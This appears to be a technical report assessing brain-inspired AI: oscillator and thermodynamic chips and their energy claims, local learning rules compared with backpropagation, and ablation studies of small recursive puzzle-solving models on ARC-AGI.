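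So The Next Web was wrong to put Un-0 on par with leading diffusion models. One of these, the original Stable Diffusion, produced pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, which is 64 times as many pixels as in Un-0's largest pictures. It could also illustrate almost any written description, while Un-0 is limited to a fixed list of classes.

One might also wonder how much of the picture comes from the oscillators and how much from the decoder. Sun and colleagues tested this on their own models, which resemble Un-0. Their Kuramoto model had an average FID of 5.41 over three training runs. When they removed the oscillators and fed the decoder random numbers plus a learned signal for the class, the FID rose to 10.14. When they kept the oscillators but left the couplings at their random starting values, it was 10.02. Learned couplings therefore do a lot of work, while oscillators with random couplings do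 almost none. But the decoder alone came within about 1.3 points of the full Un-0, so a respectable score on these small pictures is not by itself strong evidence that oscillators can compute. (The two groups may have trained their decoders differently, which could explain part of this.)

Sun and colleagues' models also beat Un-0 about two months after it came out, with roughly half the parameters. Such fast progress is encouraging for the approach, but it weakens the case for valuing Unconventional AI for its lead in designing these models.

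### What would a thousandfold saving require?

Un-0 doesn't save energy yet, because it is still a simulation. A digital computer must calculate how the oscillators pull on one another at each small time step, which is the work a physical chip is supposed to avoid. Whether such a chip could reach the thousandfold goal in Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) depends on how much of the total energy the oscillators could save.

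Suppose a new chip takes over work that accounts for a share *f* of a system's energy and does it with *s* times less energy. The rest of the system still uses 1 − *f* of the original energy, and the new chip uses *f*/*s*, so the total saving is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

| Share of the energy that the chip can reduce | Total saving if that share falls 1,000-fold | Total saving if that share falls to zero |
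|---|---|---|
| 59% | 2.4-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 90% | 9.9-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 91-fold | 100-fold |
| 99.9% | 500-fold | 1,000-fold |

Even if the oscillators used no energy, a thousandfold saving would require the rest of the system to use no more than a thousandth of what the whole system uses today.

The first row roughly matches Google's data centres, where the total energy per prompt is about 1.7 times what the active AI chips use. If new chips used a thousandth of the energy and nothing else changed, Google would save 59% of the total, not 99.9%. In practice it would save more, because cooler chips need less cooling, but the ordinary processors and memory in each server would still need power. Unconventional AI seems aware of the problem, since The Next Web reports that it plans to build the whole system for running models and sell its output over the network.

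The decoder also limits the energy savings. Sun and colleagues designed a circuit for a close relative of Un-0, with capacitors in place of oscillators. Each capacitor's voltage represents one of the network's values. Resistors connect the capacitors, and their conductances multiply the voltages as in a crossbar, but the resulting currents then flow back and change the voltages. They project that a core with 4,096 capacitors would use about 111 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per picture. The decoder's 86 million multiply-adds would take between 4,600 and 5,700 nanojoules on the in-memory chips described above. Running the decoder on a GPU brings the total to on the order of a millijoule, or a million nanojoules.

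So the core would use about 2% of the energy even with a very efficient decoder, and making the core a thousand times more efficient would barely reduce the total. A company that wants to save more energy on pictures like these should work on the decoder, which is an ordinary neural network and could run on other companies' chips.

Sun and colleagues still expect a very large saving overall. They project a total of about 5,900 nanojoules per picture, orders of magnitude below what they measured for conventional generators on an Nvidia L40S GPU. If that estimate held up, a thousandfold saving on small pictures would be believable. But it combines several best cases. They simulated a detailed circuit of only 64 capacitors and extrapolated to 4,096. Their total for the core includes the power of the capacitor circuits, the couplings and the class signals, but not the power needed to read the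 voltages. The decoder estimate assumes that the in-memory chips always run at their measured efficiency, whereas the GPU figures were measured on real programs. At the H100's rated peak, the decoder's arithmetic would take only about 30,000 nanojoules, so a GPU used more efficiently might do much better than the one in the test.

### Wiring

Connecting the oscillators is probably the hardest part. The largest Un-0 has 16,384 oscillators. If each one influences every other, there are about 134 million pairs, and each pair needs a physical connection with an adjustable strength. Wang compares two real chips of the same area, 1.44 square millimetres, made with the same process. One has 560 oscillators, each connected only to its neighbours, while the other connects every oscillator to every other and has room for only 30.

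Thirty oscillators form 435 pairs. At that density, 134 million pairs would cover about 0.44 square metres, more than 500 times the area of an H100. Both chips used a fairly old manufacturing process, and a newer one would shrink this area considerably, but it would have to shrink more than 500-fold to fit on one chip the size of an H100. Splitting the network between chips would bring back the long wires that use so much energy in today's computers.

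The connections also use power. Wang starts from measurements of a chip that other researchers built to solve optimisation problems. Its 1,440 oscillators, each with about eight connections, together draw 460 milliwatts. Scaled up to 3,136 oscillators with 24 connections each, the chip would draw 2.3 watts, or 23 microjoules per picture if a picture takes 10 microseconds. Wang cites estimates of 7 to 79 millijoules for digital generators, which is about 300 to 3,400 times as much. Connecting every oscillator to every other would raise the chip's energy use to about 2.5 millijoules and reduce the saving to between 3-fold and 32-fold. Wang calls full connection "physically prohibitive at scale". One of the paper's two authors helped to found the company that released Un-0 in the same month.

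Sun and colleagues project a much lower energy use for a fully connected network, 81 nanojoules. Their circuit would draw more power, about 8 watts, but they expect it to finish in about 10 nanoseconds, a thousandth of the time in Wang's estimate. Neither figure comes from a chip that generates pictures, so it is hard to know which is more accurate. A fast circuit also doesn't solve the problem of area.

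The obvious answer is to use fewer connections, and Wang shows that this can work on simple pictures. The simulated oscillators sit on a grid and connect only to others nearby. Extra hidden oscillators, which aren't part of the picture, help pass information around, and the couplings change three times during each run. The FID on handwritten digits worsened from 27.6 to 43.0 without the hidden oscillators, and to 62.7 when the couplings stayed fixed. The design has no decoder, so the oscillators produce the picture themselves.

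The design also needed a reference signal that pushes each oscillator towards particular phases. With the plain Kuramoto equation, the FID was 289, far too high for recognisable digits. Handwritten digits are much easier to generate than colour photographs, and it is not clear that a sparse network could match even Un-0's current quality on CIFAR-10. The company improved its scores by adding oscillators. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 oscillators lowered the FID by 2.25 points but multiplied the number of pairs by 16.

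Un-0's method of prompting adds another difficulty. Some of its couplings depend on the class, so a chip would have to rewrite them whenever a user switched classes, such as from cat to ship. Writing to analogue devices is slow compared with the nanoseconds a run might take, and each device may need checking afterwards. Sun and colleagues' models avoid this by keeping all the couplings fixed and giving each oscillator a single adjustable signal for the class. These models also score better than Un-0, which suggests that a chip designer could do the same without hurting performance.

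### Noise and variation between devices

Every disturbance in an analogue circuit changes the answer a little, whereas small disturbances don't affect a digital circuit because a slightly low 1 still counts as a 1. Manufacturing also leaves small differences between devices that are supposed to be identical. In the example with two oscillators, suppose both were designed to run at 10 radians per second but one came out at 10.1. With a coupling strength of 1, they would settle about 3 degrees apart instead of in step. A single error of that size may be harmless, but a large network has thousands of oscillators and perhaps millions of couplings, all slightly wrong in different ways.

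In simulations, the models tolerated imprecise hardware fairly well. Sun and colleagues rounded the stored values in their models to 4 or 5 bits and added random errors of up to 5%, and the FID never rose by more than half a point. Some of the Kuramoto scores improved, so the changes were probably no larger than the ordinary variation between training runs. Sun and colleagues had included these errors in training. Wang got similar results with 4-bit couplings and a little noise, but the FID on digits nearly doubled when the noise was four times as strong, and doubled with 2-bit couplings.

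This tolerance matters because extra precision takes a lot of energy in analogue hardware. In Wang's design, each extra bit of precision in the coupling strength doubles the number of circuit elements, so going from 4 bits to 8 would multiply the energy by 16. A digital multiplier also grows with precision, but much more slowly. Image generation suits low-precision hardware because a few slightly wrong pixels don't matter. Un-0 provides no evidence on whether a chain of reasoning in a language model would survive the same errors.

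Real oscillator chips have so far done things other than run AI. *Scientists synchronize 105,000 nano-oscillators in just 45 nanoseconds* (Ferreira, July 2026) reported a result that was impressive in both size and speed, but AI was only one of the possible future uses. Synchronizing many oscillators is also easier than getting them into a chosen pattern, which requires a different strength for each connection. According to The Next Web, Unconventional AI told reporters in June that it would soon release chip schematics, but gave no date for commercial hardware.

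### Thermodynamic computing

Thermodynamic computers use thermal noise to compute. Heat makes the electrons in any circuit jiggle at random, and ordinary chips use signals thousands of times stronger than this noise so that it never flips a bit. A thermodynamic computer uses signals of about the same strength as the noise. Its components change state at random but spend more time in low-energy states, and engineers try to set the couplings between components so that these states represent useful answers. Thermodynamic computing competes for the same customers as brain-inspired chips, and its advocates promise even larger energy savings.

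The largest reported energy reduction is ten-billionfold, for image generation, a figure Tom's Hardware attributed to Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025) describes a simulated computer with 784 units that display a picture and 512 hidden units. The training program starts with a picture of a digit and lets it fade into noise. At each step, it calculates how likely the computer would be to reverse that step, and adjusts the couplings between units to make the reversal more likely. After training, the simulated computer can start from noise and drift towards something that looks like a digit. Whitelam trained it on only three digits and described the result as a proof of principle.

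Such a large number could arise because the simulated units have very small energies, about 10*kT* each, where *kT* is the typical energy of thermal noise (about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature). All 1,296 units together come to roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and a single 32-bit addition on a digital chip takes nearly 400 times as much. Almost any comparison between the two will therefore produce an enormous ratio if it leaves out the electronics that set up the thermodynamic computer and read its answer. If those electronics used even 1% of the energy of a conventional system, the total saving could not exceed 100-fold.

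Training is expensive as well. In related work, Whitelam and his colleague Corneel Casert trained a simulated thermodynamic network to recognise handwritten digits. Casert used 96 GPUs and more than a trillion simulated runs, and Berkeley Lab acknowledges that this costs considerably more than training a digital network. The thermodynamic network got 93% of the test digits right, according to the Molecular Foundry (2026), the Berkeley facility where Whitelam works. Small conventional networks have done better for decades. Whitelam and Casert were still looking for partners to build the hardware.

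Extropic, an American startup, has a more concrete design. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip made entirely of ordinary transistors. Its basic component is a circuit whose output flips at random between −1 and 1. An input voltage controls how often the output is 1. In the simplest case, the chance of a 1 is 50% if the weighted inputs from the circuit's neighbours add up to zero, 88% if they add up to 1, and 12% if they add up to −1. A grid of these circuits tends to settle into patterns that the weights between them favour.

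Earlier designs were very slow because they used one large grid to represent every possible picture. A grid that had settled on an aeroplane would almost never switch to a dog, because all the patterns in between were improbable. Extropic's design instead uses a chain of up to eight grids. Each one removes some of the noise from a picture and passes it on, so no grid has to make a large change.

The company estimates the energy needed for each picture by multiplying the number of random updates by the energy per update. A picture takes about 20 nanojoules, based on eight grids of 70 by 70 circuits, 250 rounds of updates per grid and about 2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per update. Jelinčič and colleagues conclude that the chip would use about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU needs to generate black-and-white pictures of clothing of the same quality.

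They measured only the random circuit in the laboratory. They estimated the energy for communication, timing and control from physical models, and generated the pictures in a simulation on GPUs. They are generous to the GPU in assuming that it reaches its advertised efficiency. But the task is extremely simple, because each picture has 784 pixels, each either black or white.

When Wang ran Extropic's published code on pictures with shades of grey, its FID was worse than that of Wang's own oscillators (108 versus 28 on digits, and 113 versus 81 on clothing). Wang is linked to a competitor and so is not a neutral judge, but Jelinčič and colleagues also say that representing each grey pixel with several two-valued circuits makes the shades noisy.

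Extropic says in *thermodynamic computing from zero to one* that it has since developed hardware called the Thermodynamic Sampling Unit. The 10,000-fold figure does not come from this hardware. When the paper appeared in a journal, The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* noted that the random circuit was still the only part of the design to have been physically demonstrated. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* presents a larger machine, built from a million random bits of this general kind. Its lead researcher, Kerem Çamsarı, has co-founded a startup to sell such hardware for AI, but he says it is still an open question whether machines based on randomness can beat conventional ones on cost and speed, even on the tasks that suit them.

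Extropic's projected energy saving for the whole system fell from 10,000-fold to roughly tenfold when it tried colour pictures. Its simulated chip could not handle the CIFAR-10 pictures directly, so Jelinčič and colleagues added a conventional neural network to translate between the pictures and the chip's random bits. With the chip's help, this network could be about ten times smaller than a conventional generator of the same quality. But it still had to run on ordinary hardware, where it would use about a tenth of the conventional generator's energy, far more than the chip itself.

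## Can brain-like learning rules replace backpropagation?

A few brain-like learning rules now come within a few percentage points of backpropagation on hard tasks. They estimate the slopes that backpropagation calculates, still use backpropagation inside large blocks of the network, or do both. The savings measured so far are in memory and waiting time, not energy.

### Why do neuroscientists doubt that brains use backpropagation?

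In the late 1980s, soon after backpropagation became popular, researchers raised the main objections to it as a model of learning in the brain. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) describes two serious ones. The first, known as the weight transport problem, is that the backward pass has to use the same weights as the forward pass. Synapses carry signals mainly in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections that kept matching the strengths of the first as they changed.

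The second objection is that backpropagation requires the error to travel back through the network without affecting the neurons' activity, whereas known feedback connections in the brain do affect it. Backpropagation also needs separate forward and backward phases, and each neuron would have to store its activity from the first phase until the error arrived in the second. Bartunov and colleagues knew of no evidence that straightforwardly supports such phases.

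These objections count against the textbook procedure, but a brain might still make similar weight changes in another way. Most of the rules below are attempts to find one.

### What would a local rule save?

A local learning rule changes a connection's weight using only information available nearby, such as the activity of the two neurons the connection joins. It could save memory, because a layer would not have to keep its intermediate results until the error came back from later layers. It could also reduce data movement and let layers update without waiting for one another.

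The clearest measurements come from *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which split a 1.2-billion-parameter language model across eight GPUs. With backpropagation, the first GPU had to hold intermediate results for eight batches of text while it waited for error signals to return. Giving each GPU's block of layers its own learning signal cut the peak memory for these results from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes. The freed memory allowed larger batches, and training ran up to 1.44 times as fast. Sending nothing backward also halved the traffic between GPUs. In a test on two GPUs joined by a slow link, conventional training slowed by 51%, compared with about 1% for SOLO.

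The savings depend on how engineers divide the work among GPUs. When each GPU ran the whole model on different text, a SOLO model with 2 billion parameters trained about 15% more slowly than with backpropagation.

Analogue chips might gain more from brain-like learning rules. According to *Dependence of Equilibrium Propagation Training Success on Network Architecture* (2026), engineers must either train a physical network in simulation, as Unconventional AI did with Un-0, or use a physics-based method, which exists only for certain systems. A simulation cannot include every small flaw in a particular chip, but a chip that adjusted its own weights could learn to work around its flaws.

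### How the rules work

We can compare several learning rules using the two-weight network from the first section. It multiplies an input *x* by *w* to get a hidden value *h*, then multiplies *h* by *v* to get the output. Suppose *x* is 2, *w* is 0.5, *v* is 1 and the correct output is 3. Then *h* is 1, the output is 1 and the squared error is 4.

Backpropagation computes a slope of −4 for *v*. The slope for *w* is 2(output − 3) × *v* × *x*, or −8. With a step size of 0.05, *v* rises to 1.2 and *w* to 0.9. The output becomes 2.16 and the error falls to 0.71.

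**Hebbian learning** strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. In its simplest form, the change in *w* is the step size times *xh*, which is 0.1 here. That is the right direction, but *w* would also rise if the right answer were 0, because the rule doesn't use the answer. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity refines Hebbian learning for spiking neurons by strengthening a synapse if its input spike arrives shortly before the neuron fires and weakening it if the spike arrives shortly after.

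Brain-like learning rules can find useful patterns in unlabeled data. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, cites a Hebbian network that reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with an output layer to classify them. Chen's own backpropagation network reached about 93.7%. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) note in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* that engineers building large spiking networks mostly use surrogate gradients instead of brain-like rules.

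**Feedback alignment** avoids the weight transport problem by sending the error back through fixed random weights. If *b* is one of these weights, the slope for *w* becomes 2(output − 3) × *b* × *x*. When *b* is −0.5, the slope is +4, so *w* falls to 0.3 while *v* still rises to 1.2. The output drops to 0.72 and the error rises to 5.2.

The network still recovers if the steps are small enough. *w* keeps falling until *h* is negative. The output can then rise only if *v* falls too, and eventually *v* reaches −1 and *w* reaches −1.5, which gives the right answer of 3. By then *v* has the same sign as *b*, so the random feedback pushes *w* in the right direction. In a larger network, the forward weights similarly adapt until the random feedback is useful. A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the final error straight to every layer, so all layers can update at once.

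**Predictive coding** treats each layer as a prediction of the next one and adds up the squared prediction errors:

*E* = (*h* − *wx*)² + (*y* − *vh*)²

During training, the program fixes the output *y* at the right answer and lets *h* settle where *E* is lowest. In the example, *E* is (*h* − 1)² + (3 − *h*)², so *h* settles at 2. Both prediction errors are now 1. The weights then change according to the errors and activities next to them:

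change in *w* = 2 × step size × (*h* − *wx*) × *x*

change in *v* = 2 × step size × (*y* − *vh*) × *h*

Each weight rises by 0.2. The output becomes 1.68 and the error falls to 1.74, a smaller drop than backpropagation achieved with the same step size. The weight transport problem is also not fully solved, because the pull on *h* while it settles depends on *v*.

**Equilibrium propagation** suits physical systems that settle into a low-energy state, such as networks of resistors or oscillators. The system settles once freely, then again while a weak force nudges its output towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two states, divided by the strength of the nudge. As the nudge gets weaker, the result gets closer to the gradient that backpropagation computes.

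In the example, if the energy is half of *E*, the output is free to move, and the nudge adds 0.01 times the squared error, the estimated slope for *w* is −7.69, close to the true −8. Comparing a nudge towards the answer with an equal nudge away from it gives −8.01. But the nudge moves *h* only from 1 to about 1.04, a change that noise in an analogue circuit could easily hide.

**The forward-forward method**, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, has no backward pass. The network processes a positive example, such as a picture with its correct label, and a negative one, such as the same picture with a wrong label. Each layer has a "goodness", typically the sum of its squared activities. The layer adjusts its own weights so that goodness rises above a threshold for positive examples and falls below it for negative ones. A layer with activities of 1 and 2 has a goodness of 5. If the threshold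 is 4, the method treats this as a 73% chance that the example is positive.

### Image tests

Bartunov and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test of such rules on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The results were poor. Feedback alignment classified 6.9% of the test pictures correctly and backpropagation 28.6%. Target propagation, which sends back desired activities instead of errors, got less than 2%. (Even backpropagation did badly because the researchers didn't let different parts of the network share weights, which brains presumably can't do.)

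Results since then have been much better. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that each network classified correctly.

| Rule | Network | Brain-like rule | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment (2018) | Layers without shared weights | 6.9% | 28.6% |
| Direct feedback alignment (2026 test) | ViT-Tiny, a small transformer | 0.7% | 73.6% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment (2026) | ViT-Tiny | 66.3% | 73.6% |
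| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment (2026) | ResNet-32, a convolutional network | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Equilibrium propagation with predictive coding (2026) | VGG10, a 10-layer convolutional network | 66.2% | 67.7% |

The most impressive result, in the last row, comes from Rain AI, the chip startup that Sam Altman backed. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) combined the two methods and came within 1.5 points of backpropagation. However, they simulated the network on GPUs, where the method takes more work than backpropagation. The network worked best with about as many settling steps as layers, and the most accurate version has to settle twice for each picture. They say it is unclear whether hardware could run this kind of network efficiently.

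Other groups have used equilibrium propagation or close variants on physical devices, including networks of resistors, elastic networks and a machine made by the quantum computing company D-Wave. Kerjan and colleagues describe all these demonstrations as very small. So although the method has worked on ImageNet, it has not done so on physical hardware.

Depth alone is a weaker test. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) used predictive coding to train networks of up to 128 layers, which they believe no local rule had done before. Their networks correctly classified about 98% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and about 89% of the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. But MNIST is so easy that Kerjan and colleagues' five-layer network got 99.7% with either backpropagation or equilibrium propagation.

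The nonlinear version of direct feedback alignment replaces the fixed random weights with small networks that learn how each part of the main network affects the output. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) divided each ImageNet network into only three blocks and kept backpropagation inside each block. Accuracy fell when the blocks were smaller. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, ResNet-32 scored 68.0% with backpropagation, 55.4% with four blocks and 50.5% with 16. But if all the blocks could update at the same time, the backward pass would take less than a quarter as long.

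Forward-forward networks have improved from about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Hinton's original paper to 91.3% in Chen's, 2.4 points behind a matched network trained with backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, the gap grew to 5.9 points. On larger images from 100 ImageNet classes, Chen's method reached only 49.4%, while a bigger, unmatched network trained with backpropagation reached 75.6%.

Chen also tested the claim that forward-forward saves memory. On a GPU with 8 gigabytes, it used 7.9 gigabytes and processed 138 images a second. Backpropagation used 4.2 gigabytes and processed 157, because Chen ran it on smaller batches and added up the results before each update. A memory saving over backpropagation can therefore disappear when engineers use this standard memory-saving technique with backpropagation.

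### Language models

Language models are a harder test and matter more to investors. The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (Qin and Huang, 2026) estimated most of a small model's gradients from forward passes alone. This used 34.5% less memory than backpropagation, but the model's perplexity was 387, compared with 150 using backpropagation.

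SOLO did far better. Yin and colleagues used it to train a model with 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens, and this appears to be the largest competitive model trained with any form of local learning. The model had a perplexity of 21.6 and averaged 45.8% on six language tests, compared with 20.9 and 46.1% for the same model trained by backpropagation.

SOLO is only loosely brain-like, though. The 2-billion-parameter model has 24 layers in two blocks of 12, with ordinary backpropagation inside each block, so the method stops the error at just one of the 23 boundaries between layers. The first block learns by predicting the next token itself, using a copy of the final layer's weights from the previous training step. This needs extra layers, which add 11% to 13% to the computation. Kerjan and colleagues' 10-layer image network is probably the largest competitive example in which every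 layer learns from its neighbours.

Feedback alignment has also run on optical hardware at this scale. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer with 1.07 billion parameters partly with light. A laser beam carried the error through a material that scattered it at random, in effect multiplying it by a large random matrix. About 330 million parameters received the optical signal directly, and backpropagation within each block handled much of the rest. The model could read only 24 tokens at a time. The result shows that the hardware works, but it isn't evidence of an energy saving. The optical processor used less than 30 watts, but conventional computers had to run alongside it during training, which took about 20 hours instead of 2.

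### Tuning and hardware, or worse credit assignment?

One explanation for the remaining gap is that researchers have spent decades choosing network designs, starting weights and training settings that work well with backpropagation. Bartunov and colleagues offered this as a possible reason for their poor results and said it would be premature to dismiss the other learning rules.

Kerjan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. On small versions of ImageNet images, changing how they measured the output error shifted their five-layer network's accuracy by about 11 points. Switching between backpropagation and equilibrium propagation changed it by 0.2 points or less. If they had tuned only one method, they might have blamed the learning rule for a gap that came from the settings.

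Hardware may also have helped backpropagation. Pourcel, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation*, attribute its dominance to a "hardware lottery", in which the algorithm that best fits the available chips succeeds. GPUs suit backpropagation's large matrix multiplications, but Al Mubasher and Awad argue that sparse local updates use these chips poorly. On a digital computer, backpropagation also finds all the slopes with only about as much computation as one more forward pass, according to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026).

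The hardware argument explains why local rules are slow and why few people have tried them on large models, but it doesn't directly explain why networks trained with them are less accurate after the same number of passes through the same data. The lower accuracy must come from either the tuning or the rule itself.

The other explanation is that local rules are worse at identifying which weights caused an error. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) identify two such problems in forward-forward learning. All the layers change at once, so each one learns from inputs that keep shifting. Later layers also represent different pictures in increasingly similar ways, so they add little. The proof of the first problem gives only an upper limit on the resulting error, and it holds only while the weights stay fairly close to their starting values. But they also observed training runs that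 improved quickly and then stalled, as the theory suggests.

The successful rules also tend to be the ones that imitate backpropagation most closely. Equilibrium propagation's slopes approach backpropagation's as the nudge gets weaker. Lin and colleagues' learned feedback matches backpropagation's error signals better than random feedback does. Yin and colleagues tested SOLO with random, separately learned and shared output weights. The average similarity to backpropagation's slopes (1 is a perfect match) was 0.32, 0.52 and 0.70 respectively, and perplexity improved in the same order. *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* adds an occasional backpropagation step to help very deep networks train properly.

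Both explanations are probably right, but for different rules. Worse credit assignment seems to better explain the results of forward-forward and plain direct feedback alignment, which fall further behind backpropagation as the task gets harder. Tuning could explain much of the small gap left by equilibrium propagation, which is designed to compute the same slopes as backpropagation. A company using equilibrium propagation should therefore expect, at best, roughly the same model quality as with backpropagation, and would have to make its money from cheaper hardware.

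A good way to test whether tuning or credit assignment explains the gap between the two methods would be to train language models of several sizes with every layer as its own block. Both methods would need the same data and the same tuning budget, including the freedom to change the network's design. Tuning would be the likelier cause if the gap kept shrinking as the models grew, and credit assignment would be likelier if the gap levelled off well above zero.

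So far, SOLO's performance gap with backpropagation has narrowed as models grow but widened with more blocks. With four blocks, its perplexity was 11.2% worse than backpropagation's at 340 million parameters and 6.1% worse at 2 billion. At the larger size, the gap with four blocks was still about twice the gap with two. Yin and colleagues didn't try eight blocks because the extra prediction layers would have raised the computation per token by 89% in their smallest model.

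Even a clear result on GPUs would leave the hardware question open. Answering it would require building a chip that trains itself to the same accuracy as a GPU-trained network, then comparing the total energy each used.

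## How have brain-inspired models done against ordinary ones?

A few brain-inspired models have matched much larger ordinary ones on particular tests, but no independent evaluation has yet found that a brain-like feature was the main reason. In the best-studied case, a small puzzle solver from Sapient Intelligence, most of the gain came from a training method that works almost as well with an ordinary transformer. Most of these models run on GPUs and learn by backpropagation rather than by the local rules described in the last section, but they organise their computation in ways inspired by the brain.

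### Two modules at two speeds

Sapient released its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. Its design draws on three ideas from neuroscience (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2025): brain areas form a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and feedback connections let the brain refine its first attempt. So HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. Both consist of four transformer layers with the same structure, according to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), and the whole model has about 27 million parameters.

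Each module keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates whenever it runs. In each cycle, the fast module runs twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's state, and then the slow module runs once. One pass consists of two cycles, or six module runs and 24 layers of computation, after which HRM reads an answer from the slow module's state. It can make up to 16 passes, each starting from the states the last one reached, so an answer can take 384 layers of computation, although the model stores only eight. During training, the program corrects the weights after every pass, so HRM is trained repeatedly to improve a half-finished answer.

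Sapient's main claim for HRM was its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. HRM scored 40.3%, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 34.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at 21.2%. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 21.0%. Sapient's co-founder William Chen told Fortune (2025) that the model gained its depth of reasoning "just with a change in the architecture".

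HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, while the language models solved none. Wang, Li and colleagues also report nearly perfect Sudoku results, but only after training HRM on 3.8 million puzzles.

### The ablation test

An ablation test removes or replaces one part of a system, retrains it and measures how much worse it does. If the score hardly changes, that part contributed little. Sapient's comparison with the ordinary transformer was not a clean ablation test, because HRM had both the two-speed modules and the repeated passes, and either could have produced the gain.

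ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, separated them. For *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, it put an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters into HRM's training set-up and kept the repeated passes. The table gives the results as *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports them.

| Model | One pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
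| Ordinary transformer | About the same as HRM | 35.7% |
| HRM | 19% | 39.0% |

Repeated passes added 20 points to HRM's score. The two-speed design added about 3 points with repeated passes and roughly nothing without them. ARC Prize puts the largest gap between HRM and the transformer at about 5 points, and even that may overstate the design's benefit, because HRM did more computation.

The passes mattered mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass to answer.

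Refinement through feedback, the part that worked, was one of Sapient's three ideas from the brain, so Sapient could fairly call it brain-inspired. But engineers had already put a similar loop around a transformer in an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, so finding the idea didn't require neuroscience.

ARC Prize also tested HRM on 100 hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%. The 9-point drop from the public set is fairly large, but with only 100 puzzles, chance could explain much of it. The testers called 32% impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, HRM scored 2%, which they did not consider meaningful progress.

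The comparison with language models was less fair than it looked. A language model is given a puzzle's examples when it is asked to solve the puzzle, whereas HRM is given only the new grid and an identifier for the puzzle, having learned during training which rule goes with which identifier. Its training therefore has to include the examples (though not the answers) from the puzzles it will be tested on, and it cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training. HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles.

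### A smaller model without the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, thought HRM's biological arguments made it hard to tell which parts were useful. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. It keeps two states, but she describes them simply as the current answer and working notes. The network updates the notes six times, then updates the answer, and repeats.

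With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. A version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of the hard Sudoku puzzles. The TRM paper won first prize among the papers in the 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Her ablations on Sudoku suggest why. Going back to two separate networks lowered the score from 87.4% to 82.4%, and using four layers instead of two lowered it to 79.5%. By far the largest drop, to 56.5%, came from restoring HRM's training shortcut, which sends the error back through only the last run of each module. Wang, Li and colleagues had defended this shortcut partly by arguing that the brain could plausibly do something similar. In TRM, ordinary backpropagation through a full cycle worked much better.

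TRM kept HRM's brain-inspired idea of working at two speeds, updating its notes more often than its answer. Keeping only one state cut the Sudoku score to 71.9%, and splitting the notes into several states cut it to 77.6%. Jolicoeur-Martineau showed that the separate modules and the biological reasoning were unnecessary, but did not show that the two speeds are useless.

Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, tested whether adding a third state that changes at an intermediate speed would improve HRM, TRM and a related model. They found no consistent benefit. But they had only one GPU, and none of their models solved more than a handful of puzzles, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

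Even TRM is now far behind the best language models. Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison includes Grok 4, which scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI and Small Models* puts leading language models at 70% to 80% on ARC-AGI-2, while small networks like TRM are still in single digits.

### Few parameters, but a lot of computation

The parameter counts of 27 million for HRM and 7 million for TRM leave out most of what these models store. Each puzzle has an identifier with 512 learned numbers, and so does each rotated, flipped or recoloured version of it. Neri and colleagues count 449 million parameters for these identifiers, of which there are about 876,000. Including them brings HRM to 476 million parameters and TRM to 456 million.

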